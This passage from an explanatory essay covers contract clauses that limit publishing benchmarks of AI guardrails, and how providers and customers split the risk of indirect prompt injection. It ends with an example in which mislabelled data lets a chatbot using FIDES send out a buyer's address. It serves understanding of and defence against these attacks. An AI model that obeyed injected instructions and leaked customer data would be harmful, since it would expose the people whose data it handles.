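Some software contracts include a DeWitt clause, named after a database researcher, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without permission. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, quotes one for Google's Spanner database that requires Google's written consent. The clause is for Spanner, so it isn't evidence that Google restricts tests of Model Armor.

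By contrast, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used service terms that let anyone test its services on two conditions. Testers must give AWS everything it needs to repeat the test and include the same information in anything they publish. They must also let AWS test their products and publish the results, whatever their own terms say. AWS doesn't explain the conditions in those terms, but *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), a post on a database blog, suggests that the second lets Amazon respond to rivals that use DeWitt clauses.

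Repeatability, usually a strength in a test, creates a problem for security tests. A researcher who gives a provider a private collection of attacks can't be sure that the provider won't train on it. If it does, the next test with the same attacks would mean much less. A rival vendor also has to consider whether it wants Amazon to publish results for its product.

These clauses don't seem to have stopped research on guardrails. ML6, Wavestone and IBM's researchers have all published results for commercial products. It is more likely that the clauses deterred some tests from being run at all, which would be hard to count. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that many terms of use for AI discourage good-faith research and restrict competition, and that courts have strong reasons not to enforce them. They acknowledge that this would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, and would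 prefer legislation to set the limits.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Terms of service for generative AI commonly disclaim any assurance of quality, even for paying customers, and make users responsible for what they do with the output. Providers' technical advice divides responsibility similarly. Microsoft tells customers in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* to assume that injections will happen and some will succeed. It recommends combining guardrails, information-flow control, limited permissions and human approval, and warns that these measures add complexity, delay and false alarms. Because no combination suits every system, each customer has to evaluate its own.

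Providers have a good technical reason not to promise more. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem a company can "solve" and move on from. Microsoft can't know which tools a customer has connected to its agent, or how much damage those tools could do.

Guardrail prices are also too low to cover a guarantee. The retailer would pay Microsoft about $380 a month to check a billion characters. If Microsoft covered a $50,000 loss from one missed injection, it would spend about 11 years of the retailer's fees. A provider that accepted this risk would have to charge far more or insist on controlling which tools the agent could use. But a provider that pays nothing for missed attacks has less reason to reduce them.

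Microsoft could make a firmer promise about FIDES, because FIDES's checks don't depend on a model's judgement. But Microsoft supplies only the software, and the retailer's developers have to label the data. If they mark sellers' product pages as trusted and forget to mark buyers' addresses as private, FIDES will work as designed and still let the chatbot send out a buyer's address.
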